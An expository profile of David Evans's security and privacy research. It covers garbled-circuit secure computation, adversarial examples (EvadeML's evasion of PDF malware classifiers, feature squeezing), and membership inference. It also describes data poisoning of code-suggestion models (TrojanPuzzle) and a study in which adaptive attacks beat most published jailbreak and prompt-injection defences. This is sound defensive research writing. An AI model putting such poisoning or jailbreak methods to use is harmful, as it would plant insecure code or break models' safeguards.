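# David Evans on adversarial machine learning and the security and privacy of machine learning systems

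## From computer security to machine learning: secure computation, 1999 to 2018

David Evans is a professor of computer science at the University of Virginia who works on the security and privacy of computing systems, and since the mid-2010s mainly of machine learning systems. Much of this work is in adversarial machine learning, which studies how learning systems behave when someone tries to make them fail or to extract secrets from them. Evans came to the field from program analysis and cryptography. In cryptography especially, researchers must specify what an attacker can do before claiming that anything is secure, and Evans does the same in his later work on machine learning.

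Evans earned bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees at MIT and has been at Virginia since the fall of 1999. The first research paper listed in Evans's *Publications*, from 1994, is about LCLint, a tool that checks C programs against the programmer's notes on how the code should behave. John Guttag of MIT was a co-author. LCLint's successor, Splint, could flag likely buffer overflows, where a program may write past the end of a block of memory and let an intruder in. David Larochelle and Evans published that method in 2001.

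In the mid-2000s the group turned to security through diversity. N-Variant Systems (2006) proposes running several versions of one program side by side on the same input. The versions differ so that an input that takes over one should make another visibly misbehave, and a monitor raises an alarm when they diverge. The design has no secret key for an attacker to guess. This was an advantage because a year earlier Ana Nora Sovarel, Evans and Nathanael Paul had shown how a remote attacker could recover the key of another defence, instruction set randomization, piece by piece.

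According to his *Short Bio*, Evans was program co-chair of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2009 and 2010, where he started the "Systematization of Knowledge" papers, which organize and evaluate existing results instead of reporting new ones. In 2017 he was program co-chair of CCS, the ACM's main security conference. He reached his largest audience through the online course company Udacity, where more than 500,000 people have enrolled in an introductory course built around writing a search engine and more than 70,000 in one on applied cryptography.

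### Classifiers, training data and threat models

A classifier, such as a spam filter, is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A developer builds one from training data rather than writing its rules by hand. The training data are examples labeled with the right answers, and the developer runs an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the examples well enough. The result is called a model. It may have billions of parameters, so the developer cannot tell just by reading them how the model will treat an unfamiliar input or what traces of the training examples remain in it.

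A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Attacks on machine learning depend heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, as anyone can who downloads a published model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, like a customer of an online service. A defence that works against a black-box attacker may fail immediately against a white-box one, so calling a classifier "robust" means little without a stated threat model.

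Evans's work in cryptography dealt with a different attacker: the other participant.

### One garbled AND gate

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Andrew Yao introduced the idea in 1982 with the example of two millionaires who want to learn only which of them is richer. In *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018) define security by comparison with an imaginary world in which everyone gives their input to a trusted third party, who returns only the answer. A protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve only what would also be possible in that world.

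Yao's method, the garbled circuit, is still the basis of many of the fastest systems. A programmer can express any computation of fixed size as a circuit of logic gates, joined by wires that each carry a 0 or a 1, so one gate is enough to show how the method works. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. For example, Alice holds a secret bit a and Bob holds a secret bit b, each recording whether its owner would agree to a merger.

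Alice, the generator, picks two long random strings for each of the three wires, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. These strings, called wire labels, are A0 and A1 for her input, B0 and B1 for Bob's, and C0 and C1 for the output. For each combination of inputs, she then encrypts the label of the correct output, using the two input labels together as the key.

| a | b | a AND b | What Alice encrypts | Key |
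|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | C0 | A0 and B0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | C0 | A0 and B1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | C0 | A1 and B0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | C1 | A1 and B1 |

She shuffles the four encrypted rows and sends them to Bob, the evaluator, along with the label for her own bit. If her bit is 1, that label is A1, but Bob sees only a random string and cannot tell whether it stands for 0 or 1.

Bob now needs the label for his bit. He can't ask for B1 by name, because Alice would then know his bit, and she can't send both B0 and B1, because he could then open two rows and compare them. A separate protocol called oblivious transfer avoids both problems. Alice puts in both labels and Bob puts in his choice. Bob receives the label he chose and learns nothing about the other one, and Alice learns nothing.

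With one label per input wire, Bob can decrypt exactly one row. The random pointer bits on his labels identify that row, so he does not have to try all four. Decrypting it gives him the label C0 or C1. If this is the last gate, he uses a short table from Alice to translate the label into a 0 or a 1. Otherwise the label becomes half of the key to a later gate, and Bob continues through the circuit without knowing the value on any intermediate wire.

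### Making it practical

Secure computation remained theoretical for some twenty years. Fairplay, the first notable general-purpose implementation, appeared in 2004 and took more than seven seconds to find the median of two sorted lists of ten numbers each, using a circuit of 4,383 gates. Early systems also generated and stored the whole garbled circuit before evaluating it, so large computations ran out of memory.

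Two of Evans's doctoral students did much to change this. The UVA Security Research Group's *Graduated PhD Students* lists Yan Huang's 2012 thesis on practical two-party computation and Samee Zahur's 2016 thesis on programming abstractions for it. In *Faster Secure Two-Party Computation Using Garbled Circuits*, Huang, Evans and colleagues (2011) removed the memory limit by pipelining. Alice sends each garbled gate as soon as she makes it, and Bob evaluates it as soon as he has its input labels, then reuses the memory. They need to store only the plain layout of the circuit, which is small by comparison.

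Huang and colleagues ran circuits of more than a billion gates at about 10 microseconds per gate. At that speed, 100,000 gates per second compared with roughly 625 for Fairplay, a billion gates still take close to three hours. Their test problems included face recognition and genome comparison, where people have clear reasons to want privacy. Evans and colleagues attribute perhaps a factor of ten of the improvement since Fairplay to faster computers and networks, and most of the remaining three to four orders of magnitude to better techniques.

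Someone still had to write the circuits. *Obliv-C* (Zahur and Evans, 2015) extended the C programming language to let programmers mark a variable as `obliv`, meaning that it stays encrypted while the program runs. An ordinary program follows one branch at each "if", and anyone who saw which one would learn something about the data. So in a statement such as `obliv if (x > y) x = y;` the program does the same work whether or not the condition is true. A small selection circuit either updates x or leaves it alone, and neither party can tell which. Both parties must call an explicit reveal function to see a secret value.

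By then the bottleneck was the network. Researchers measure a gate's size in ciphertexts, the encrypted rows that Alice must send, and they had already found several ways to send fewer. In row reduction, Alice chooses an output label that makes one row all zeros, so she doesn't have to send that row. In free XOR, the two labels of every wire differ by the same secret string. Bob can then evaluate an XOR gate, whose output is 1 when its inputs differ, by combining the two labels he holds, without a table. A stronger form of row reduction brought every gate down to two ciphertexts, but it fixed both output labels, so they no longer had the common difference that free XOR needs.

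Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, found a way to have both savings.

| Technique | Ciphertexts per XOR gate | Ciphertexts per AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Classical garbling | 4 | 4 |
| Row reduction (1999) | 3 | 3 |
| Free XOR with row reduction (2008) | 0 | 3 |
| Stronger row reduction (2009) | 2 | 2 |
| Half gates (2015) | 0 | 2 |

Let a and b now be the values on any two wires inside the circuit, which neither party knows. Alice picks a random bit r, and the AND gate splits in two:

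a AND b = (a AND r) XOR (a AND (r XOR b))

Alice knows r, so she knows one of the inputs in the first half. In the second half, Bob can safely learn r XOR b, which tells him nothing about b because r is random, and he can read it from the pointer bit he already holds. When one party knows an input to an AND gate, the gate needs two rows instead of four, and row reduction removes one of them. Each half therefore needs one ciphertext, and the XOR that joins them needs no ciphertext.

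With ciphertexts of 16 bytes, a million AND gates take 64 MB under the classical scheme and 32 MB with half gates. The fairer comparison is with free XOR and row reduction, which take 48 MB. Half gates save 33 percent of that, which Zahur and colleagues report as their best bandwidth result. Bob has to compute two hashes per AND gate instead of one, but running time on their benchmarks still fell by up to 25 percent and energy use by up to 20 percent.

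They also proved that two ciphertexts is the minimum for a class of schemes that included every practical method then known. In 2021 Rosulek and Roy got below that bound with a scheme outside the class. Their paper, *Three Halves Make a Whole*, split the labels in half, which reduced an AND gate to 1.5κ + 5 bits, where κ is the length of a label. For 128-bit labels that is 197 bits, or about 25 MB for the same million gates. Acharya, Azari and colleagues, in *Securely Instantiating ‘Half Gates’ Garbling in the Standard Model*, still count half gates among the most efficient schemes and note their wide adoption, although their security proof, like that of free XOR, needs stronger assumptions about the hash function than Yao's original construction does.

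### When the other party cheats

Everything so far assumes that Alice and Bob follow the protocol. The 2018 book by Evans and colleagues, a guide for researchers and people who want to build MPC applications, keeps this assumption in its chapters on basic protocols, efficient implementation and memory access. Such parties, called semi-honest, run every step as written but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Evans and colleagues concede that this attacker looks very weak, but argue that semi-honest security is hard enough to achieve, that stronger protocols often start from it, and that it fits some real cases, such as a partner who is trustworthy today but whose stored records a thief might copy next year.

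A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. Alice could garble a different gate from the one they agreed on, such as one that outputs Bob's bit, and Bob would not notice because he sees only random strings. The standard remedy is cut-and-choose. Alice sends many garbled copies of the circuit, and Bob makes her open a random selection so that he can check them, then evaluates copies from the rest. Using many copies multiplies the computation and communication required.

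Dual execution is a compromise that needs less computation. Payman Mohassel and Matthew Franklin proposed it in 2006, and Huang, Jonathan Katz and Evans developed it further in 2012. The parties run the ordinary protocol twice, swapping roles the second time, then use a small, fully secure test to check that the two results agree. A cheater can learn at most one bit about the other party's input, from whether the test fails, and whether that leak is tolerable depends on the application.

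Protection against malicious parties has also become much faster. By the book's figures, an implementation from 2008 processed about 0.13 gates a second, and one from 2017 processed more than 800,000 on a fast local network. Some kinds of cheating cannot be prevented, even in principle. In a two-party protocol, one side gets the result first, and a cheater can then refuse to send the last message. MPC also cannot stop a party from lying about its own input, since that party could have lied to a trusted third party as well.

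### From sugar beets to the cloud

The early deployments of MPC were small and specialized. Danish farmers used it to auction sugar-beet contracts without showing their bids to Danisco, the country's only processor. In Estonia, privacy law kept the education ministry and the tax board from pooling their records, so researchers used a three-party computation to test whether IT students were failing to graduate because employers hired them too early. They found no correlation between working and graduating late. In Boston, employers submitted salary data for a study of pay gaps. In each case, MPC allowed a use of data that law or mistrust had blocked. Evans and colleagues thought in 2018 that its use as an extra layer of privacy in applications that could work without it was still to come.

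In February 2014, Evans gave a keynote at Microsoft Research on the long-term future of multiparty computation. In *Multiparty Computation in 2029: Boom, Bust, or Bonanza?* (Evans, 2014), he looked back in steps of 15 years, to 1999, 1984 and 1969, and then 15 years ahead. He asked the audience where the technology should be by 2029.

Three years short of that date, "bust" looks wrong, but the size of the success is harder to judge. Bogdanov (2024), in *Signs of Life for Secure Multi-Party Computation in Protecting Data*, reported adoption in the public sector, advertising technology, finance and healthcare. He works for Cybernetica, the company behind the Estonian study, yet he chose a modest title. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) describes how such systems run in practice. Operators often place the parties with different cloud providers, such as Amazon and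 Microsoft, so that no one company is a single point of attack. The parties then exchange very large amounts of data over long-distance links, and the bandwidth for this was still a main cost ten years after half gates.

### What the answer gives away

Evans came to machine learning partly through MPC. From 2016 on, his group published protocols that let several data owners train a shared model, later with added noise. In 2018, the UVA Security Research Group listed both secure computation and adversarial machine learning among its current projects.

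MPC protects the inputs and intermediate values of a computation, but it does not limit what the output reveals. In the AND gate example, if Bob's bit is 1, meaning he favours the merger, the output equals Alice's bit. He therefore learns her position whichever way she chose, even though the protocol worked correctly. Similarly, if two firms securely compute their average salary, each can use its own figure to work out the other's. Evans and colleagues call this output leakage and point to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what an algorithm outputs, as the main way to control it. In 2018 they described the combination of MPC and differential privacy as in its infancy.

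A trained model is a much larger output than a single bit. Hospitals that train a classifier together under MPC never see each other's patient records, but each receives the model's parameters, which any patient's record may have influenced.

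## Making models err: adversarial examples and poisoned data, 2016 to 2024

By 2016 Evans's group was also studying attackers who want a model to give wrong answers. An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a model err. Research on the subject grew so fast that by May 2018 a Google Scholar count put it on course for more than 1,200 papers that year. That month Evans gave the keynote at a workshop on deep learning and security in San Francisco. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, argued that the field's usual definitions were probably wrong and might be misleading researchers.

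His oldest example was the Trojan horse, which the Trojans classified as a gift when it was really an invading army. Any definition of an adversarial example needs a way to establish what an input really is, and the keynote compared two. The choice matters in practice because, as the slides put it, "definitions suggest attacks", and they also suggest defences.

### Same behaviour, new label

In one definition of adversarial examples for malware, the attacker starts with a working malicious file, the seed, and alters it. The altered copy is an adversarial example if the classifier labels it benign and it still does the same harm as the seed when a victim opens it. The two files need not resemble each other in any other way.

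This definition leads almost directly to an attack in which the attacker repeatedly alters a file and checks what it does. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) automated that search with a system called EvadeML and tested it against two PDF classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost. PDFrate relies mostly on metadata and on the number, size and position of the objects in a file. Hidost uses the way those objects are nested, and its designers had built it to resist evasion. The attack was black-box and relied on the classifier's score for how malicious each file looked.

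EvadeML imitates biological evolution. It makes randomly altered copies of the seed, then opens each one in an isolated virtual machine to see whether it still tries to contact the same internet addresses. It discards the copies that don't, favours those that score as less suspicious, and alters those again until one is classified as benign.

The experiment used 500 seeds from an archive of 10,980 malicious PDFs. Most of the others were excluded because they showed no network activity in the virtual machine, a limit of the test setup that a real malware author would not face. Hidost also missed many of the remaining files before they were modified, detecting only 502 of 1,384. EvadeML found an evasive version of all 500 seeds against both classifiers. On one desktop computer, this took just under six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost.

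Xu and colleagues traced the failure to what the classifiers had learned. For example, PDFrate's most important feature was the number of fonts in the file. Malware authors rarely bother to include text, so few malicious files in the training data had any fonts, while nearly all ordinary documents have them. Malware authors can easily change that habit. Of the evasive versions of the seeds made for Hidost, 77.6 percent also got past PDFrate, while versions made for PDFrate got past Hidost for only two seeds.

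Operators might lower the score at which they raise an alarm, but the search still succeeded when the group halved PDFrate's threshold. They might also hide the score, which Xu and colleagues thought in 2016 could make their search infeasible. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) described an attack that needed only the verdict, using the same two classifiers and the same 500 files. Evans concluded that defenders should design against a clear threat model, because a defence aimed at one attack tends to stop only that attack.

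### A small distance

What an image shows depends on human perception, which no virtual machine can check, so most researchers use a distance instead. They call an altered image an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong and it lies within a small distance, ε, of an image the model gets right. The L0 distance counts the pixels that changed, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. The distance-based definition assumes that such a small change cannot alter what the image shows. Among the workshop's papers, Evans counted six that used this definition and three that used the behavioural one.

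If attackers can make only small changes, a defender can erase such changes and see whether the model's answer differs. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) did this with simple image filters. One filter turns each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, into pure black or white. An attacker who shifts a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 gains nothing, because both values become black. Another filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes isolated specks.

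The detector runs the model on the original image and on each filtered copy. For each copy, it computes a score by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities predicted for the copy and for the original. Suppose the model gives "cat" 95 percent and "dog" 5 percent on the original, and 10 and 90 percent on a filtered copy. The score is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7 out of a maximum of 2, which is highly suspicious. The detector rejects the image if the largest score from any filter exceeds a threshold. The group set that threshold to reject no more than 5 percent of legitimate training images, then measured the results on other images.

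| Images | Successful adversarial examples detected | Legitimate images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures) | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The keynote slide for ImageNet gives 85 percent detection with under 5 percent false alarms, but the paper reports 8.3 percent false alarms. The detector also performed below its average against the fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest attacks, catching 43 percent of successful examples on ImageNet and 21 percent on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspected that the filters work better against small changes and that this attack makes larger ones.

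All these figures are for attackers who did not know about the detector. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, built one against an earlier version of feature squeezing by searching for images that fooled the model both before and after filtering. It succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. The defence forced larger changes to the MNIST images, raising the average L2 change from 1.38 to 4.76, but He and colleagues still judged that very small. On CIFAR-10, the detector's scores were, on average, less suspicious for the attack images than for the untouched originals.

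Xu and colleagues got the attack code from He's team and ran it against their newer detector, on MNIST only. It succeeded 68 percent of the time when any wrong answer counted, and 24 percent when the attacker wanted the digit the model ranked least likely. Many of the resulting images looked obviously tampered with. When the group trimmed every pixel change to at most 0.3, a common limit in the field, success fell to 1 percent or less. That test is weak evidence, because an attack whose changes are trimmed afterward is easier to withstand than one that searches within the limit from the start. Randomizing the black-and-white cutoff reduced the 68 percent success rate to 17 percent, but an attacker who planned for the randomness raised it to about 46 percent. Xu and colleagues left robustness to adaptive attackers for future work.

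### Three objections to distance

In the keynote, Evans made three objections to the definition behind his own group's defence. Any model that sorts inputs into classes has boundaries between those classes, so it will have adversarial examples, and finding one proves little. The usual drawing of a few points near a line is misleading because images have thousands of dimensions, and in that space every image lies close to a boundary and to nearly every other class.

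The limit on the attacker is also unrealistic. EvadeML's altered files could differ from the seed file in hundreds of places, and no victim would compare the two. Finally, all adversarial examples count equally under the definition, although a bank cares much more about some mistakes than others, and an attacker finds some much easier to cause.

Two months later, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), at Google Brain and Princeton, took the second of these points much further. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, they looked for a real system whose attacker would have to make changes no human could notice, and found no compelling case. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture heavily to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. An attacker could knock over a stop sign instead of subtly altering it so that a self-driving car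 misreads it, which was a popular example in the literature. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is almost invisible, but for most images it counts as a large change. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that there may be good reasons unrelated to security for studying small changes, but they criticized papers that claimed to make systems safer without saying from whom. They also noted that three papers had together shown 18 published defences to be weaker than first reported.

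### Which errors matter, and how few are possible

Evans and his doctoral student Xiao Zhang set out to repair the distance definition, first by replacing its assumption that all errors are equal. Their method, cost-sensitive robustness, uses a table to assign a cost to each kind of mistake. For a malware detector, passing a malicious file as benign might cost 1 and flagging a harmless file might cost 0. Training then uses an existing technique to compute an upper bound on the damage any small change could do, and tries to reduce that bound for the costly mistakes. Evans (2019) demonstrated the method in a set of lecture slides, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, using MNIST, where the trainer could choose to protect the odd digits or the even ones. The method still assumed an attacker who makes small changes.

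Zhang and Evans then took up the more basic question of whether robust image classifiers are possible. Several theorists had proved that, for certain idealized kinds of data, any classifier that makes some errors must have adversarial examples. If photographs were like that data, no image classifier that makes some errors could be robust.

The proofs rest on concentration of measure. In a concentrated space, even a small region, holding perhaps 1 percent of the inputs, lies close to almost all of the rest. If a classifier errs in that region, an attacker can push nearly any input into it with a small change. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, define adversarial risk as the probability that a random input has a misclassified input within distance ε. Intrinsic robustness is the best robustness that any classifier with at least a given error rate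 could reach on a given data distribution. The definition requires some error because a perfect classifier would have no region to push inputs into.

One case has an exact answer. Take inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, with a classifier that errs on 5 percent of them and an attacker who can move an input by an L2 distance of 1. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Since Φ(−1.645) = 0.05, the classifier could place all its errors where the first coordinate is below −1.645. The attacker can push an input into that region if its first coordinate is below −0.645. A theorem from the 1970s, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, proves that no other arrangement of the errors exposes fewer inputs, so for every such classifier:

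adversarial risk ≥ Φ(−1.645 + 1) = Φ(−0.645) ≈ 0.26

An error rate of 5 percent becomes at least 26 percent under attack, and intrinsic robustness is 74 percent. If the attacker can move inputs by 3, the error rate is at least 91 percent. A distance of 3 is small in this space, because with 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, two random inputs are typically about 40 apart.

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so the group had to estimate from samples. Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for an error region, built from boxes or balls, that holds enough of the sample and has as few other images as possible nearby. They proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the numbers of samples and shapes grow together, but their practical search could return a region much worse than the best one. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm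 Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), Prescott, Zhang and Evans instead searched over flat cuts like the one in the Gaussian example. The table shows the lowest adversarial risk each method found, where ε is the L∞ limit.

| Data | Required error | Boxes (2019) | Flat cuts (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Gaussian, ε = 1 (true value 26.0%) | 5% | 89.8% | 26.4% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
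| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |

The Gaussian row is a check on the methods because the correct answer is known, and the older method's estimate is far off. On CIFAR-10, the newer method estimates intrinsic robustness at about 93.7 percent, close to the 95 percent maximum for a classifier with 5 percent error. Trained classifiers were far less robust than this. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the main cause of the classifiers' vulnerability, at least on these benchmarks.

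The result shows that a harmless place to put the errors exists, but it gives no method for building the better classifier, and a learning algorithm may be unable to put the errors there. For instance, real classifiers tend to err on images whose correct label is doubtful, while the best flat cut is chosen without regard to labels. Zhang and Evans addressed this in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), which restricts the search to error regions where the labels are uncertain enough.

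### Attacks on a budget, and poisoned training data

Fnu Suya, another of Evans's doctoral students, studied how many queries black-box attacks need. An attacker can craft adversarial examples on a local model and hope they transfer to the target. This takes one query per image, but it worked only 3.4 percent of the time when the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer on ImageNet. An attacker can also query the target repeatedly to learn which changes help, which worked 95.4 percent of the time but took about 45,000 queries per success. Suya's hybrid attack starts these repeated queries from the failed transfer attempts. According to figures in Evans's 2019 lecture, this raised the success rate to 98 percent and reduced the queries needed to about 30,000, and on CIFAR-10 it reduced them from 1,227 to 227. It barely helped against models trained to be robust. The batch version assumes the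 attacker needs only some successes, and it tries the easiest images first. To succeed on 10 percent of 1,000 images against a robust CIFAR-10 model, it needed about 830 queries, compared with about 252,000 when the attacker picked images at random. The average number of queries per image can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. In a 2024 study of evaluation pitfalls, Suya, Anshuman Suri and colleagues sorted black-box attacks by what the attacker can see and what data the attacker has. They found that some claims of a new best attack did not hold when the attack was compared with a fairer baseline.

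Data poisoning corrupts a model earlier, by planting chosen examples in its training data. In model-targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses the model the victim should end up with, then adds examples that pull training towards it. Suya, Evans and colleagues proved in 2021 that for simple models with a well-behaved training objective, the result gets as close to the chosen model as the attacker likes, given enough planted examples. In 2023 they studied why poisoning that aims only to raise the overall error rate works poorly on some datasets. For linear models, they found that the attacker can do little when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the rules on acceptable data leave little room for extreme examples. Code-suggestion models are exposed to poisoning because they learn from public code, which anyone can write. *TrojanPuzzle* (2024), by Hojjat Aghakhani, Evans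 and others, showed that planted files could teach such a model to suggest insecure code even when no file contained the full insecure pattern that a scanner would look for.

Hannah Chen, Yangfeng Ji and Evans reported in 2022 that language models can make two opposite errors. A fickle model changes its answer when a rewording keeps the meaning, and an obstinate model keeps its answer when a small edit reverses the meaning. They found that training against fickleness alone made models more obstinate, so they proposed training against both at once.

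### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Evans's publication list has no paper on adversarial examples or poisoning from 2025 or 2026, when his group worked mainly on language models. Image classifiers still fall well short of the estimated limits. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues set a record of about 74 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at the same ε of 8/255. They estimated that people would score only about 90 percent on such images, because some of the attacks change what the picture shows. If they are right, the distance definition is wrong to assume that changes within this ε, the one researchers most often test, leave the picture's content the same.

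Defences for language models have followed the same pattern as feature squeezing. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

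## What models reveal about their training data, 2018 to 2026

An attacker may study a model for traces of the people in its training data rather than try to make it err. Evans's group worked on this alongside adversarial examples, and his doctoral student Bargav Jayaraman led much of the work. They began with what the finished model reveals, a problem that MPC does not solve.

The usual remedy is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record, and a training algorithm M that makes some random choices. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

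Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Researchers call ε (epsilon) the privacy budget. A second term, δ (delta), is a small allowance for failure and should be less than one divided by the number of records. Ignoring δ, one person's record can make any result at most 1.1 times as likely when ε is 0.1, 2.7 times when ε is 1, and about 22,000 times when ε is 10. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) explain that when ε is 10, a result with a probability of 0.0001 without the record could have a probability of 0.9999 with it, so anyone who saw that result could be almost sure the record was in the data.

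Training proceeds in many small steps. Each step follows a gradient, the change in the parameters that most reduces the error on the training examples. To make training private, the trainer usually limits how much the examples can contribute to each gradient and adds random noise to it. Every step uses up some of the privacy budget, so long training runs need a large ε or a lot of noise.

### Adding the noise inside the protocol

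Suppose 100 hospitals each train a model and then average the models. If each hospital adds noise before sharing its model, the noise partly cancels out, and the average has a tenth of the noise each hospital added. But one patient's record changes the average only a hundredth as much as it changes that hospital's own model, so a hundredth of what each hospital added would be enough. Nobody can safely add this smaller amount to the average directly, because they would have to see the unprotected average first.

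Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2018) solved this in *Distributed Learning without Distress* by generating the noise inside an MPC protocol, which reveals only the noisy result. With m parties, this reduces the noise by a factor of √m compared with each party adding its own. For 100 parties with 500 records each and ε = 0.5, their formulas give a noise scale of 0.008 instead of 0.08.

They offered two versions. One averages the parties' finished models in a single secure computation, which takes little computation but loses accuracy when each party has little data. The other securely combines the parties' gradients at every training step, which takes more computation but keeps its accuracy however the data is divided. In a test with 50,000 network-connection records split among 1,000 parties, both versions detected denial-of-service attacks almost as accurately as a model trained without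 privacy. These were simple linear models, and the proofs relied on a training objective with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (Wang, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to objectives without that property.

### Accuracy or a guarantee

An ε of 0.5 gives a strong privacy guarantee, but researchers training more complex models had often chosen whatever ε gave acceptable accuracy. One well-known deep learning system had a total ε of 369,200. Jayaraman and Evans set out to measure how much privacy is lost through such choices.

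They used two datasets with 100 classes each: CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of everyday objects, and Purchase-100, which groups shoppers by what they buy. They trained linear models and small neural networks on 10,000 records from each, with ε ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. They then ran membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. An attack by Samuel Yeom and colleagues uses the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on a record. Models tend to do better on examples they trained on, so the attacker labels a record a member if its loss is below the average training loss. An older attack, by Reza Shokri and colleagues, trains imitations of the target, called shadow models, to learn how such models behave on records they trained on.

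Jayaraman and Evans defined leakage as the attack's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. An attack that flags all 100 members and 30 of 100 non-members has a leakage of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

On CIFAR-100, the neural network became useful only at an ε of around 100, where it lost about 24 percent of its accuracy even under the most favourable privacy analysis. At an ε of 1,000, leakage under Yeom's attack reached 0.40. Yeom and colleagues had proved that leakage cannot exceed e^ε − 1, but this bound gives no guarantee once ε reaches about 0.69, because it then equals or exceeds 1, the maximum possible leakage.

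The attacks often did poorly. Leakage from the linear model on CIFAR-100 was only about 0.1 at ε = 1,000. The noise explains little of this, since even when the same model was trained without noise, only 56 percent of the records the attack flagged as members were in the training data. Jayaraman and Evans warned against taking comfort from such results. An experiment measures only the attacks it runs, while differential privacy also limits attacks that nobody has invented yet. The real risk lies somewhere between the measured leakage and the theoretical limit, which were very far apart in 2019.

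They also found that two models with the same ε can leak different amounts. Newer methods of analysis need less noise to prove a given ε, and the protection depends on the noise. On one task, a newer method at ε = 10 gave about the same accuracy and leakage as adding up the privacy budgets did at ε = 500.

In a March 2021 talk, Evans still held that substantial guarantees for complex models required so much noise that the models became useless, though very little noise often seemed to defeat the known attacks. The loss in performance has since shrunk. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch at ε = 2, and said it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

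### Why base rates matter

These experiments used equal numbers of members and non-members, which real attackers rarely face. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the example of a model trained on patients admitted to a hospital during an epidemic. The non-members are the rest of the city. What matters to the attacker, and to a patient who might be exposed, is how often the attack is right when it labels someone a member. This is its precision. With γ non-members for every member:

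precision = true-positive rate / (true-positive rate + γ × false-positive rate)

An attack that flags 10 percent of members and 1 percent of non-members will flag 100 of 1,000 members, and will flag more non-members as more of them are tested.

| Non-members per member | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

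The leakage measure from 2019 is 0.09 in every row, so it cannot distinguish a serious threat from a nearly useless one.

When non-members greatly outnumber members, an attacker needs a very low false positive rate, which Yeom's attack could not achieve. On an expanded version of the shopping data, nearly 1,000 of 10,000 non-members had a loss of zero, so even the strictest cutoff on loss alone flagged about 10 percent of non-members. The group's new attack, Merlin, instead adds a little random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the loss goes up. An overfitted model's loss tends to dip at each training example, so most small changes to a member increase the loss. A second attack, Morgan, requires both a high Merlin count and a loss within a chosen band. The band excludes records with almost no loss because many non-members also have almost no loss.

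| Attack on the shopping data | Precision, equal numbers | Precision, 10 non-members per member |
|---|---|---|
| Yeom | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Shokri | 73.4% | 33.1% |
| Merlin | 93.4% | 69.7% |
| Morgan | 98.0% | 97.5% |

These are the best precisions each attack could reach, and Morgan reached its figure by flagging only about one member in a thousand. It was therefore no threat to most people in the data, but it identified those few almost with certainty, a risk that an average over all records would hide. With equal numbers of members and non-members, Morgan also averaged 95 percent precision against models trained at ε = 10, though the results varied widely between runs. That ε was too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee and still too low for a useful model.

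### Membership in a language model

Language models gave more people a reason to use membership inference, including authors who suspect that a company trained on their books and researchers who worry that a model has already seen their test questions. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri, Evans and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models from 2023 with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text with a separate test set, so the group could draw members from the training set and non-members from the test set.

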